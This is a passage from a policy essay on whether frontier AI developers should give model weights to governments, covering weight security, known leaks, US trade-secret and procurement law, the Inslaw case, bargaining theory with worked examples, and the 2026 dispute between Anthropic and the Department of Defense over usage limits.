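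Putting a model in an existing secure room would not be enough to protect it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It keeps the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. It also notes that the security designs of current commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks. The draft aims to give laboratories the option of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they can't add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. A state that receives weights before then would face many of the same gaps in its own data centre.

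Tamper-resistant hardware might one day let a state run a model without being able to extract it. *AI Security Priorities*, a survey by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), ranks a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth in importance and notes that it still needs to be designed. Several of them work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories and governments, so they have an interest in more spending on security, though RAND put the paper through independent review.

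Government help against spies may also be less than a developer expects. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that US counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". The White House has directed national security agencies to help protect American AI, but it has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it created for quantum research.

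### How many thefts are known

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China's theft of an advanced model could wipe out the US lead in AI with a single click. According to Alper's Reuters report, translated into French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, few thefts of weights are publicly known, although there are many reports of distillation. Khanna wrote only to companies, but a full count would also have to cover copies held by governments and contractors.

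RAND knew in 2024 of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases, an outsider who had received a copy from the developer apparently leaked it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and neither recipient had an intelligence agency's precautions, but they are direct evidence that a leak can start with a recipient.

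*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model but, as far as is known, did not get a copy of its weights, which would have been a much greater loss. The same commentary describes how Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in late March. Competitors could learn from that code how Anthropic builds a product around a model, but they could not run Claude with it.

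The short list of thefts may mean that stealing weights is rare, or that victims don't notice or don't report it. A spy agency that ran a stolen model on a closed network would leave little evidence. Rivals may also have had less need to steal weights because distillation worked well enough. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November, in a joint report on Chinese models, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a leaked government copy would add less to what competitors can already get than Khanna's warning suggests, at least until developers can stop distillation.

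### How long a copy keeps its value

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, if a developer released a leading closed model in January, competitors could download something roughly as good in May. A competitor who stole the model from a government server in April would therefore gain about a month. A competitor would gain more from stealing a model before its release, or from continuing access to a server that receives every new version.

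The four-month gap is an average across many abilities, and a closed model may stay ahead for longer in a field that open developers neglect. The gap may be short partly because developers train open models on the outputs of closed ones, a practice called distillation. If American companies blocked distillation, open models might fall further behind, and a stolen copy would keep its value for longer.

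The copy does not get worse with age. If it can write working attack software in January, it can still do so in December, although defenders may have repaired the flaws it can exploit by then. Ageing reduces what a competitor can charge for the model and affects the price and terms a developer can get for a permanent transfer, but it does much less to reduce the harm a criminal could do with the model.

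The recipe may stay useful longer than the weights because its holder can apply it to the next model. Suppose a secret method cuts the cost of training by a third. A competitor would save $100 million on a $300 million training run and, if the method still works a year later, $300 million on a $900 million run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insight's shelf life depends on whether later methods replace it and how soon someone else discovers it independently. By their account, some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may do so for years. A developer that can't tell which kind it has should probably be more reluctant to share a recipe than a set of weights it plans to replace soon.

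### What the law protects

In US law, information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer can deliver weights under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection. But if the state then misuses them, the developer lacks the usual remedy, a federal lawsuit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, because the act does not apply to otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. A criminal statute forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that companies cannot sue under that statute, but they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release information.

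The developer may instead be able to claim compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about a company's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe payment if it discloses a secret after promising to keep it. The government owed nothing for data the company had submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. A developer therefore needs a written promise of secrecy before it delivers anything. Even then, the money would probably take years to arrive, and the competitor would still have the model. The developer could also sue a competitor that knew the material was stolen, but it would have to prove that the competitor knew, and a court in the competitor's country might not enforce the judgment.

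For ordinary defence contracts, US rules on software rights depend mainly on who paid for the development:

- Unlimited rights arise when the government paid for all of it. The government may change the software and give it to anyone for any purpose.
- Government purpose rights arise when both sides paid. The government may give the software to other contractors for government work but not for commercial use, and after a period, normally five years, these rights become unlimited.
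- Restricted rights arise when the developer paid for everything. They limit the number of machines on which the government can run the software and the people to whom it can show it.
- Commercial software comes under a separate policy, and the department generally accepts the licence that the seller offers to the public.

Government purpose rights allow the department to lawfully give a developer's program to a rival bidder, under a confidentiality agreement, so that the rival can compete to maintain or extend it. The developer can therefore lose exclusive control of its program. The competition benefits taxpayers, who would otherwise pay whatever the original supplier asked.

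A frontier model that a company trained with its own money and sells to the public should normally count as commercial, which is the safest category for the developer. Problems arise if the department pays for changes. With conventional software, the parties can often separate the publicly funded module from the rest, but fine-tuning may slightly alter every number in a model's file, so there may be no separate module. The definitions describe software in terms of programs, source code and related material, and treat databases separately, so it is unclear where a file of learned numbers belongs. A developer can also lose protection by delivering noncommercial software without the proper restrictive markings, because the government may then presume that it has unlimited rights.

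These rules do not automatically apply to prototype agreements. The Department of Defense can use what US law calls "other transactions" to buy prototypes outside most procurement regulations, and it announced OpenAI's 2025 award as an agreement of this kind. The two sides negotiate the rights themselves, so a developer with strong lawyers can get better terms than the standard ones, such as a ban on copying or a duty to delete, while one that needs the deal badly may get worse terms. If the agreement doesn't mention fine-tuned versions, the parties can't rely on the usual clauses to settle who owns them. A successful prototype can also lead to a production contract without a new competition, so terms that a small team accepted for a trial may govern a much larger programme.

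### The Inslaw case

The American company Inslaw spent more than a decade arguing with the US government about a copy of PROMIS, a program that helped prosecutors track their cases. Inslaw had developed the early version as a non-profit with federal grants, so the government could use that version freely. It became a business in 1981 and said it then paid for valuable improvements itself. In March 1982 the Justice Department gave it a three-year contract worth about $10 million to install PROMIS in federal prosecutors' offices.

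At first some offices used the program over a connection to a computer that Inslaw ran, an early form of hosted access. The department worried about Inslaw's finances and asked for a copy in case the company failed. In April 1983 the two sides amended the contract. Inslaw handed over the improved version, and the department agreed not to spread it beyond the offices in the contract until they settled who had rights in the improvements, which they never did. The department withheld payments in disputes over costs, Inslaw filed for bankruptcy in February 1985, and the department went on to install the software in more offices.

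Inslaw won at first. In 1987 bankruptcy judge George Bason found that the department "took, converted, stole" the improved program through "trickery, fraud and deceit", and he later awarded the company about $6.8 million. A federal district judge upheld most of the decision in 1989. In September 1992 the House Judiciary Committee, divided largely along party lines, reported that there appeared to be strong evidence for Bason's finding and called for an independent investigation.

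In May 1991 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed the rulings in Inslaw's favor because the company had brought its claim in the wrong court. Bankruptcy law protects a company's property from seizure, but it did not give the bankruptcy judge power over software the department already held and believed it had a right to use. The appeals court did not decide who owned the improvements, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1992.

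Later inquiries also went against Inslaw on the facts. Nicholas Bua, a retired judge whom the attorney general had appointed as special counsel, reported in 1993 that he had found no credible evidence for the company's claims, and a further Justice Department review agreed in 1994. The accused department had commissioned both inquiries. The Senate then asked the US Court of Federal Claims for advice on whether the government owed Inslaw anything. In 1997 a judge concluded that it did not, because Inslaw had not established rights in the improvements that would have limited what the department could do. A panel of three judges upheld her conclusion in 1998.

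Inslaw's supporters also alleged that officials had passed PROMIS to a businessman with political connections, who sold versions with a backdoor to foreign governments. Bua and the 1994 review rejected this allegation, and nobody has proved it in court, so the case is much better evidence about contracts than about favoured contractors. The department had a reasonable motive for wanting the copy, and the company delivered it while the two still disagreed about what the department could do with it. The final answer came 15 years after delivery, whereas an AI model whose lead lasts four months would be obsolete before the first hearing.

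### Forced technology transfer and trade treaties

A foreign state can sometimes require a developer to hand over technology in exchange for access to its market. Trade lawyers call this forced technology transfer, even though the company could usually have refused by staying out of the market. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China used ownership limits, joint-venture requirements and licensing procedures to press American companies to share technology with Chinese partners. China denied forcing anyone and described the transfers as ordinary commercial deals. Its Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, forbids officials from using administrative measures to force technology transfer. The law may deter an official from writing such a demand into a permit, but it is less likely to help a company whose application stalls until it finds a local partner.

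Some trade treaties limit when governments can demand source code. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), in force since 2018, forbids its members to demand the source code of another member's company as a condition of importing, selling or using its software. The rule covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has a broader clause that also protects algorithms expressed in source code. That clause lets a regulator or court require a company to make code available for a specific investigation or proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure.

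The exceptions cover most of the access deals a developer is likely to face. Both agreements exclude government procurement from these chapters, so a defence ministry can ask for source code as part of a purchase. The CPTPP also expressly allows source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts, and both agreements have exceptions for national security. Support for rules against demanding source code has also weakened. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its backing for similar proposals at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies.

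It is also doubtful that the clauses cover model weights. The North American agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. That fits a training program better than it fits weights, which are numbers learned in training. A government that demanded only the weights could argue that it had not asked for source code. The clauses also protect companies only from other member countries, so an American developer can't use them against a demand from the US government.

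## How a permanent transfer reduces bargaining power

A state that asks for a model's weights usually offers benefits spread over several years, such as payments, contract renewals, permits or protection, while the developer provides its whole side of the deal on the day of delivery. If the two fall out in the third year, the state can stop paying, but the developer can't take the weights back. Even if the state keeps to every term of the contract and no competitor ever sees the copy, the developer will be in a weaker position when the contract comes up for renewal, because the state will already have a version of the product and so need the developer less.

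Economists and political scientists studied this kind of problem with inventions, factories, mines and territory long before language models existed. Their arguments also apply to code, with some adjustments.

### Four explanations of the problem

A seller of information can't easily let buyers inspect it before they pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. An official who reads a developer's source code to decide whether to buy it can't return what he has learned. This problem is worst for the training recipe, parts of which an expert could understand in an afternoon. It matters much less for weights, because a ministry can use a hosted model for six months and find out what it is worth without getting a copy. Arrow also pointed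 out that any one buyer can end the seller's monopoly, because reproducing information costs little or nothing, and this applies fully to weights. He thought the law could only partly prevent this, since using information tends to reveal it and employees carry it from firm to firm.

The difficulty continues after the buyer has chosen a supplier. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, describes how many firms may bid for a contract, but the winner then invests in things that would be worth much less to any other customer. Open competition becomes a relationship that both parties would lose by leaving, a change he calls the "fundamental transformation". One side may then exploit the other's investment to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. A developer might spend a year getting its staff cleared and preparing a version of its model for classified networks.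 No bank or hospital will pay extra for that work, so once the money is spent, the department can ask for a lower price at renewal. Williamson says that the buyer is often tied in as well, because it can't get an equally good substitute on favourable terms. A state with a copy of the model already has a substitute on its own machines, so it would lose less by leaving, while the developer's investment still depends on keeping the state as a customer.

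Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, saw a similar shift in mining and oil, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how it works. Before a company invests, it has the upper hand, because it could go to another country and has skills that the host lacks. Once it has built a mine, it can't move it. Local firms learn the trade, the government needs the foreign company less, and it raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the assets, as several governments did in the early 1970s. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, quotes Vernon's version of what hosts ask at this stage: "What have you done for me lately?" A developer that delivers weights goes through the same change much faster, because the state has its own copy of the model from the first day, whereas a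 mining company runs its mine until the government takes it over.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where holding more land makes a state stronger in the next round. In each round, one state demands a certain division, and the other accepts it or goes to war, with odds that depend on how much territory each side held in the previous round. Accepting means keeping less land now and facing worse odds later. But war is destructive, so there is normally some demand small enough that accepting it is no worse than fighting, and the first state makes that demand. The states stay at peace, though one of them may gradually lose its land. Bargaining can break down if one piece of land brings a sudden jump in strength, such as a foothold across a river. The state that wants it can promise to ask for nothing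 more, but it would have little reason to keep that promise once it had crossed, so the other side may prefer to fight immediately. Weights resemble the foothold, because half of the file is useless and the whole file improves the state's position at once. The developer's equivalent of war is to refuse the deal. Refusing can be sensible even if both sides would gain from a deal whose promises they could trust. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

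### What a copy does to the price

Suppose a state values a year of a developer's hosted service at $100 million, and the service costs the developer $10 million to provide. Without a deal, the developer gets nothing and the state can use a rival's model, which would be worth $60 million to it after paying the rival. A deal creates $90 million in total, which is $30 million more than the state can get elsewhere. If the two sides divide this gain equally, the state pays the developer $25 million, which covers the developer's cost and leaves it $15 million. The state keeps $75 million, which is $15 million more than it would get from the rival.

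The general formula is

price = (value + cost − state's outside option) ÷ 2

so every extra point in the state's outside option takes half a point off the price. Equal division is only a convenient assumption, and a more patient or better-informed party may get more than half. The price would still fall under any division that gives the developer some share of the gain.

Now suppose the developer has delivered a copy. The state can run it without updates or support, and the copy is worth 75 to the state after it pays for hardware and staff. The gain from buying the hosted service is now only 15, so the price falls to 17.5. If the copy's net value is 90, there is no gain left to divide and the price falls to 10, the developer's cost. If the copy's net value is above 90, the state would do better to stop buying the service.

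All of this can happen even if the state never runs the copy. It could leave the file on a disk in a locked room and still pay 15 less each year, because both sides know that it could start using the copy. The developer would have no breach to complain about.

The effect shrinks as the copy ages. The state can fall back on either the copy or the rival, and only the better option affects the price. If the copy is worth 90 in the first year, 75 in the second and 55 in the third, the price is 10, then 17.5, then 25. The price is back to 25 in the third year because the rival's service, worth 60, is now the better fallback. The developer has lost 15 in the first year and 7.5 in the second. If the state paid the developer 22.5 on delivery, the developer's income over the three years would be the same as if it had kept the only copy, ignoring interest. The price's recovery depends on the developer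 improving its own service at least as fast as the rival does.

Hold-up makes the developer's position worse. Suppose the developer spends 10, of which 6 goes on clearance work that it must finish before the two sides agree on a price. It can no longer save that 6 by walking away, so only the other 4 affects the bargain. If the state's only alternative is the rival, the price falls from 25 to 22. If the state also has a copy worth 90, the price falls to 7, and the developer loses 3 on the year.

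A lower price is good for taxpayers, and if the developer would have built the model anyway, it is hard to say the public has lost anything. Arrow argues more generally that once information exists, society gets the most from it if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it. A government that buys frontier models at cost may save money this year but find fewer companies willing to build for it later.

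### What a copy does to usage limits

A usage limit makes a deal worth less to the state, as a higher price would. If a contract bans a use that the state would have valued at 12, the state loses 12 and will accept the ban only if the rest of the deal makes up for the loss. A developer that cares more about the ban than about profit can cut its price to cost, which leaves the state with a value of 90 before subtracting the loss from the ban. The largest loss the state would then accept is the difference between 90 and the value of its fallback.

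| State's best fallback | Net worth to the state | Price with an equal split | Costliest usage limit the state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model | 60 | 25 | 30 |
| An unsupported copy | 75 | 17.5 | 15 |
| A very good copy | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| The rival again, once the copy has aged | 60 | 25 | 30 |

With a copy worth 90, a state that dislikes a limit even slightly will do better without the deal.

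A copy also weakens any limit that the whole industry shares. If every supplier banned the same use, the state would gain nothing by changing suppliers, so it would have less reason to resist the ban. But a state that can retrain its own copy can fall back on a model without the ban, whatever the suppliers agree. The Department of Defense didn't need a copy to escape Anthropic's two bans, because it could turn to OpenAI. A rival with looser terms can therefore weaken a usage limit as much as a copy can, at least while such a rival exists.

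The first concession can also make the next one harder to refuse. Fearon found that the weaker side eventually loses almost everything if a little more territory greatly improves the other side's odds in war. If it improves them only slightly, the concessions stop at a rough balance. A state that has the weights may next ask for the right to retrain them, and then for the recipe. In the example, the state's threat to leave is more believable after delivery, because it would lose 7.5 a year by leaving instead of 15. But the developer also has less to lose by then, since its profit has fallen to 7.5, and it may decide that the rest of the contract isn't worth another concession.

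A developer that refuses a transfer keeps one source of bargaining power, but this doesn't give it more power than its own government, which has several. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June, and it didn't need a copy to do so.

### Why an upfront payment isn't enough

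The payment of 22.5 in the example fully replaces the developer's lost income but not its say over how the state uses the model, partly because removing a usage limit also harms others. A ban on mass surveillance protects the people whose records the state would otherwise search, and they get none of the money.

The two sides also can't price uses that neither has thought of. Suppose that in the third year an agency wants to use the model to decide which prisoners to release. A developer that hosts the model can object, ask for a trial first, or refuse. A developer that sold a copy in the first year can only protest. It could have asked for more money to cover unforeseen uses, but it would have had to guess how much, and the extra money still wouldn't let it refuse.

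The developer could try to keep some influence through contract terms that apply to the copy. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains why such promises are weak when a company buys its supplier. The new owner promises to intervene only when doing so would benefit both, and to share the benefits honestly. Williamson observes that none of these promises is self-enforcing. The owner controls the accounts and can present events in its own favour, and the supplier's managers can't easily prove otherwise. A state that holds a copy also holds the logs, which puts it in a similar position to the owner.

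Some people won't see the developer's reduced bargaining power as a loss. They think an elected government should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that the sale solves a problem by removing the company's veto. On that view, the upfront payment fully compensates the developer. But a developer that accepts the money should understand that it is selling its say over how the model is used, as well as the file.

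### What a promise of protection is worth

A promise to protect the developer is even harder to enforce than a promise to pay. Ukraine is the best-known case of a state making a lasting concession in return for security promises.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a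 full-scale invasion in 2022.

The United States had insisted on giving "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because it did not want to be obliged to fight for Ukraine. The memorandum set no penalty for a breach. When Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, Russia did not take part, and it could veto any action by the Security Council. After 2022 the United States and the United Kingdom gave Ukraine large amounts of military aid, but the memorandum did not require this, and they chose the amount and timing.

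A developer that trades weights for protection would be making the same kind of exchange. Ukraine completed its transfer within two years and couldn't reverse it, while the value of what it received in return depended on what three governments wanted 20 years later. Vague wording adds to the risk. For example, a government that promised to "treat attacks on the company as a matter of national security" could respond to a theft with sanctions, or with only a phone call, and still keep its promise.

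The comparison with Ukraine fails in several ways, most of which favour the developer. A developer that shares its model can go on using and selling it, whereas Ukraine gave up its warheads. The developer may also have a better model to offer the following year, while Ukraine had no better warhead to offer. A developer can sue its own government, at least over payments. Russia, which broke the central promise, wanted Ukrainian territory, but most governments want their own AI companies to survive. A developer is therefore more likely to be harmed by a government that does too little to protect it than by one that attacks it.

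Ukraine's concession also looks smaller than the developer's in other ways. Moscow had kept control of the missiles' launch codes, so it is disputed whether Ukraine could have turned them into a usable deterrent. A developer, by contrast, has full control of its model before it hands over a copy. Ukraine also received more than promises, including reactor fuel made from the warheads' uranium and American help paying for the dismantling. The case is good evidence that a security promise can fail long after the concession is complete, but much weaker evidence of how often such promises fail.

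### Protection against foreign spies

Several recent proposals would have the US government do more to protect AI laboratories. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for unreleased models. War on the Rocks (2025) adds that delay is risky because models are improving much faster than anyone can build the defences they need.

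A company can buy much of the security it needs, including guards, secure buildings and experts who test its defenses by trying to break in. But it can't lawfully intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages to learn which of the company's engineers the service is trying to recruit. It also can't check a job applicant against secret files, arrest a spy, expel a diplomat or threaten another government with sanctions. IAPS (2025), an AI policy think tank, presumably has powers like these in mind when it urges the federal government to use its "unique capabilities and authorities" against theft and tampering. These powers matter more if the attacker has many methods. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, said that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. It also buys data from commercial vendors and intercepts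 data in transit. Securing its own network won't protect a company against all of these methods.

The state learns more from giving some kinds of help than others. It can warn a developer about a hostile group, or arrest a thief, without learning much about the model. Vetting the developer's staff is more intrusive, because the state collects their names, debts and foreign contacts, and may in effect decide whom the developer can employ. Sensors on the developer's network could show when a large training run starts and how long it lasts. An agency that inspects the building learns where the weights are and who can reach them, and it would need the same information to take the weights.

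This knowledge also affects the price. Suppose the developer in the example claims that its service costs 20 to provide, when the true figure is 10. If the state believes the claim, the formula gives a price of 30. If the state's inspectors have seen the electricity bills and the staff list, the state won't believe it, and the price is 25. The inspectors may work for a different agency that keeps such details from the purchasing office, but the developer can't check whether it does.

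In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks that governments will take more control of frontier AI whatever developers want, because the security risks are real. He thinks the American moves so far all lead to more control over information and more concentrated power, though he describes them as neither malicious nor part of a clever plan. He worries that frontier AI could end up with the intelligence agencies or with capricious political appointees, so he wants security measures that distribute some of the power. By that standard, a deal that gives the protecting agency a copy of the weights looks poor, because a single agency would then hold the model, the staff files and the plans of the building.

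War on the Rocks reports that companies and some conservatives reply that the laboratories already have strong reasons to protect themselves. They do have strong reasons to prevent their own losses, but a theft could harm the country more than the company. If the company would lose 20 and the country 100, the company has little reason to spend more than 20 on preventing the theft, so there is a good case for public help. The example also suggests that the developer shouldn't have to give up its weights in return, because a government that stands to lose 100 has its own reason to protect even a company that refuses to share anything. The government might still help cooperative companies first, but it would also be harmed if it carried out a threat to leave a leading laboratory undefended.

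Delivering a copy could weaken the state's reason to protect the developer. The state would still want to keep the weights secret, because a thief would get the same model the state has. But it would care less whether the company stayed in business, at least until it wanted a better model.

### Why a state might keep its promises anyway

Governments pay most of their bills, often without a court order. A state that expects to buy from the same developer every year has a good reason to pay. In the example without a copy, refusing to pay the bill would save the state 25 once, but it would lose the 15 a year that it gains from having this developer instead of the rival. Two more years of service are therefore worth more to it than the saving. If it holds a copy worth 75, the bill is 17.5 and the yearly loss is 7.5, so it takes three years of service to outweigh the saving. If the copy is worth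 90, the state loses nothing by refusing to pay. These figures assume that the copy keeps its value; if it lost value over time, the later years would matter more. However, an official who expects to leave in 18 months may not care about the third year.

Concern for its reputation can restrain a state even if it doesn't expect to deal with the same developer again. If it takes one company's weights and then drops the company, the next one will ask for more money in advance or refuse to deliver a copy. But other companies have to hear about it, and they may not if the contract is secret. They also have to see it as a warning rather than a chance to replace the dropped company. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Department of Defense suggests that a competitor may see the chance instead, though OpenAI says that deal is cloud-only.

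A company's allies can make it harder for a state to break its promises. Eden and colleagues cite a study of two American copper companies in Chile. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country, and it obtained nearly full compensation when Chile nationalised it in 1971. Anaconda had built no alliances inside Chile and got nothing. A developer might look for similar support from cloud firms, legislators or other governments that use its models.

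Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, say that international investment agreements now also give foreign investors legal protection from unwanted renegotiation, and so advise governments to get the first contract right. A developer with a data centre abroad might benefit from such an agreement but, like the treaty clauses on source code, it would not normally protect the developer from its own government.

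The most convincing reply is that the company can still withhold its next model. According to Eden and colleagues, researchers who tested Vernon's theory outside mining and oil found much weaker support for it, especially in high-technology manufacturing, where a company could keep the host country dependent by continuing to bring new technology. A study of foreign companies in India between 1973 and 1985 found that those with more advanced technology were better at holding on to their original terms. In Mexico, the government was strongest when foreign car makers first wanted to enter the market, and the companies gained power afterwards, partly because they could promise further technology. Even Canada's oil industry, which couldn't remove the oil, defeated a national energy programme with the help of the US government by moving rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments.

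An AI developer is closer to the car makers than to the copper mines if it sells the weights but keeps the recipe. If it sells the recipe too, it is closer to Kawasaki, whose Chinese customer learned to design its own trains. The reply also depends on models continuing to improve and the developer staying ahead of its rivals. The developer also loses this protection if the contract gives the state a right to every future version, because the state's copy then never becomes outdated and the price in the example stays at 10 for as long as the deal lasts.

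## How a state can penalise a developer that refuses its terms

A developer that withholds its next model, or insists on limits to the present one, has to consider what the state might do in return. The best-documented example so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over terms of use. It is evidence of what a government can do to a developer beyond cancelling its contract, and of how much of this American courts will allow. The dispute doesn't show how a government would treat a developer that refused to hand over its weights, because Anthropic had already supplied the models to the department or its contractors, and nothing in the court record suggests that the department asked for Claude's source code.

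### From trusted supplier to supply chain risk

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the defence department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. In August it agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Throughout this period, Anthropic banned the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

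The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to give up the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. A supplier that signs such a clause can't forbid any lawful use, and in practice the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful.

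Anthropic objected partly because it thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be able to buy phone location records from a data broker without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them into a history of each person's movements. Anthropic also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious the consequences of a mistake could be. Amodei explained this to the department by email and argued publicly for similar limits in a January essay and a February interview with the New York Times.

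Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies, and anyone affiliated with the department, from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

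The following afternoon, President Trump replied on social media by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". After the announcement, Michael, the department's negotiator, finished a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

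| Measure | Who had to stop using or dealing with Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency | A California judge ruled it unlawful retaliation and barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, 27 February | Every company that does business with the US military, in all its dealings | The California judge struck it down; the government concedes that no statute allowed it |
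| Designation under section 3252 of Title 10, 3 March | Contractors and subcontractors on national security systems | The California judge struck it down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 3 March | The department, and contractors in their work for it | In force; Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider |

### Why the boycott mattered more than the contract

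In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that one side's power over another equals the other side's dependence on it. A party is more dependent if it badly wants what the other controls, and less dependent if it can get the same thing elsewhere. The ability to get it elsewhere is the outside option from the bargaining examples.

By Emerson's rule, the contract gave the department very little power over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic reported in February 2026. A smaller developer would be in a much weaker position. If it had revenue of $300 million a year, with $100 million of that coming from the defence ministry, the ministry could threaten to cut its revenue by a third simply by not renewing the contract.

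Hegseth's ban on commercial activity would have given the department far more power, because it reached Anthropic's other customers. An engineering firm that builds radar for the navy and uses Claude to write its invoices would have had to give up either the navy work or Claude, and would almost certainly have given up Claude. Anthropic could manage without the department because it had so many other customers, but under the ban, keeping many of them would also have depended on the department's goodwill.

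Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 14% of annual revenue at the February rate, or 20 times the most the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic was suing over the damage when it gave this estimate, but the government did not rebut it. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model.

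Losing computing power might have hurt Anthropic more than losing sales, because a developer without it can't serve its customers or train its next model. Amazon and Google provide much of Anthropic's computing power, and both also sell cloud services to the department. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them, too, to choose between Anthropic and the department.

The ban lasted less than a month, so how well it would have worked is hard to judge. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Lin suspended the ban, Trump's order and the section 3252 designation. The government later argued that Anthropic's growing revenue showed it had suffered no real stigma, but Lin gave little weight to growth that came after she suspended the measures. By November Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion on the stock market, according to an interviewer quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely”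 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), even though the FASCSA designation was still in force. A company with less money, or one in a country with slower courts, might have given in before a judge heard its case.

Penalties like these can also influence companies that the government never names. Several trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". Emerson thought that weaker parties could reduce a stronger party's power by combining against it, and Anthropic got some support of this kind, including a brief from 38 people who work at major AI companies. But OpenAI made its own agreement with the department hours after Trump's order, which made the department less dependent on Anthropic just when Anthropic most needed that leverage.

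### The Pentagon's case

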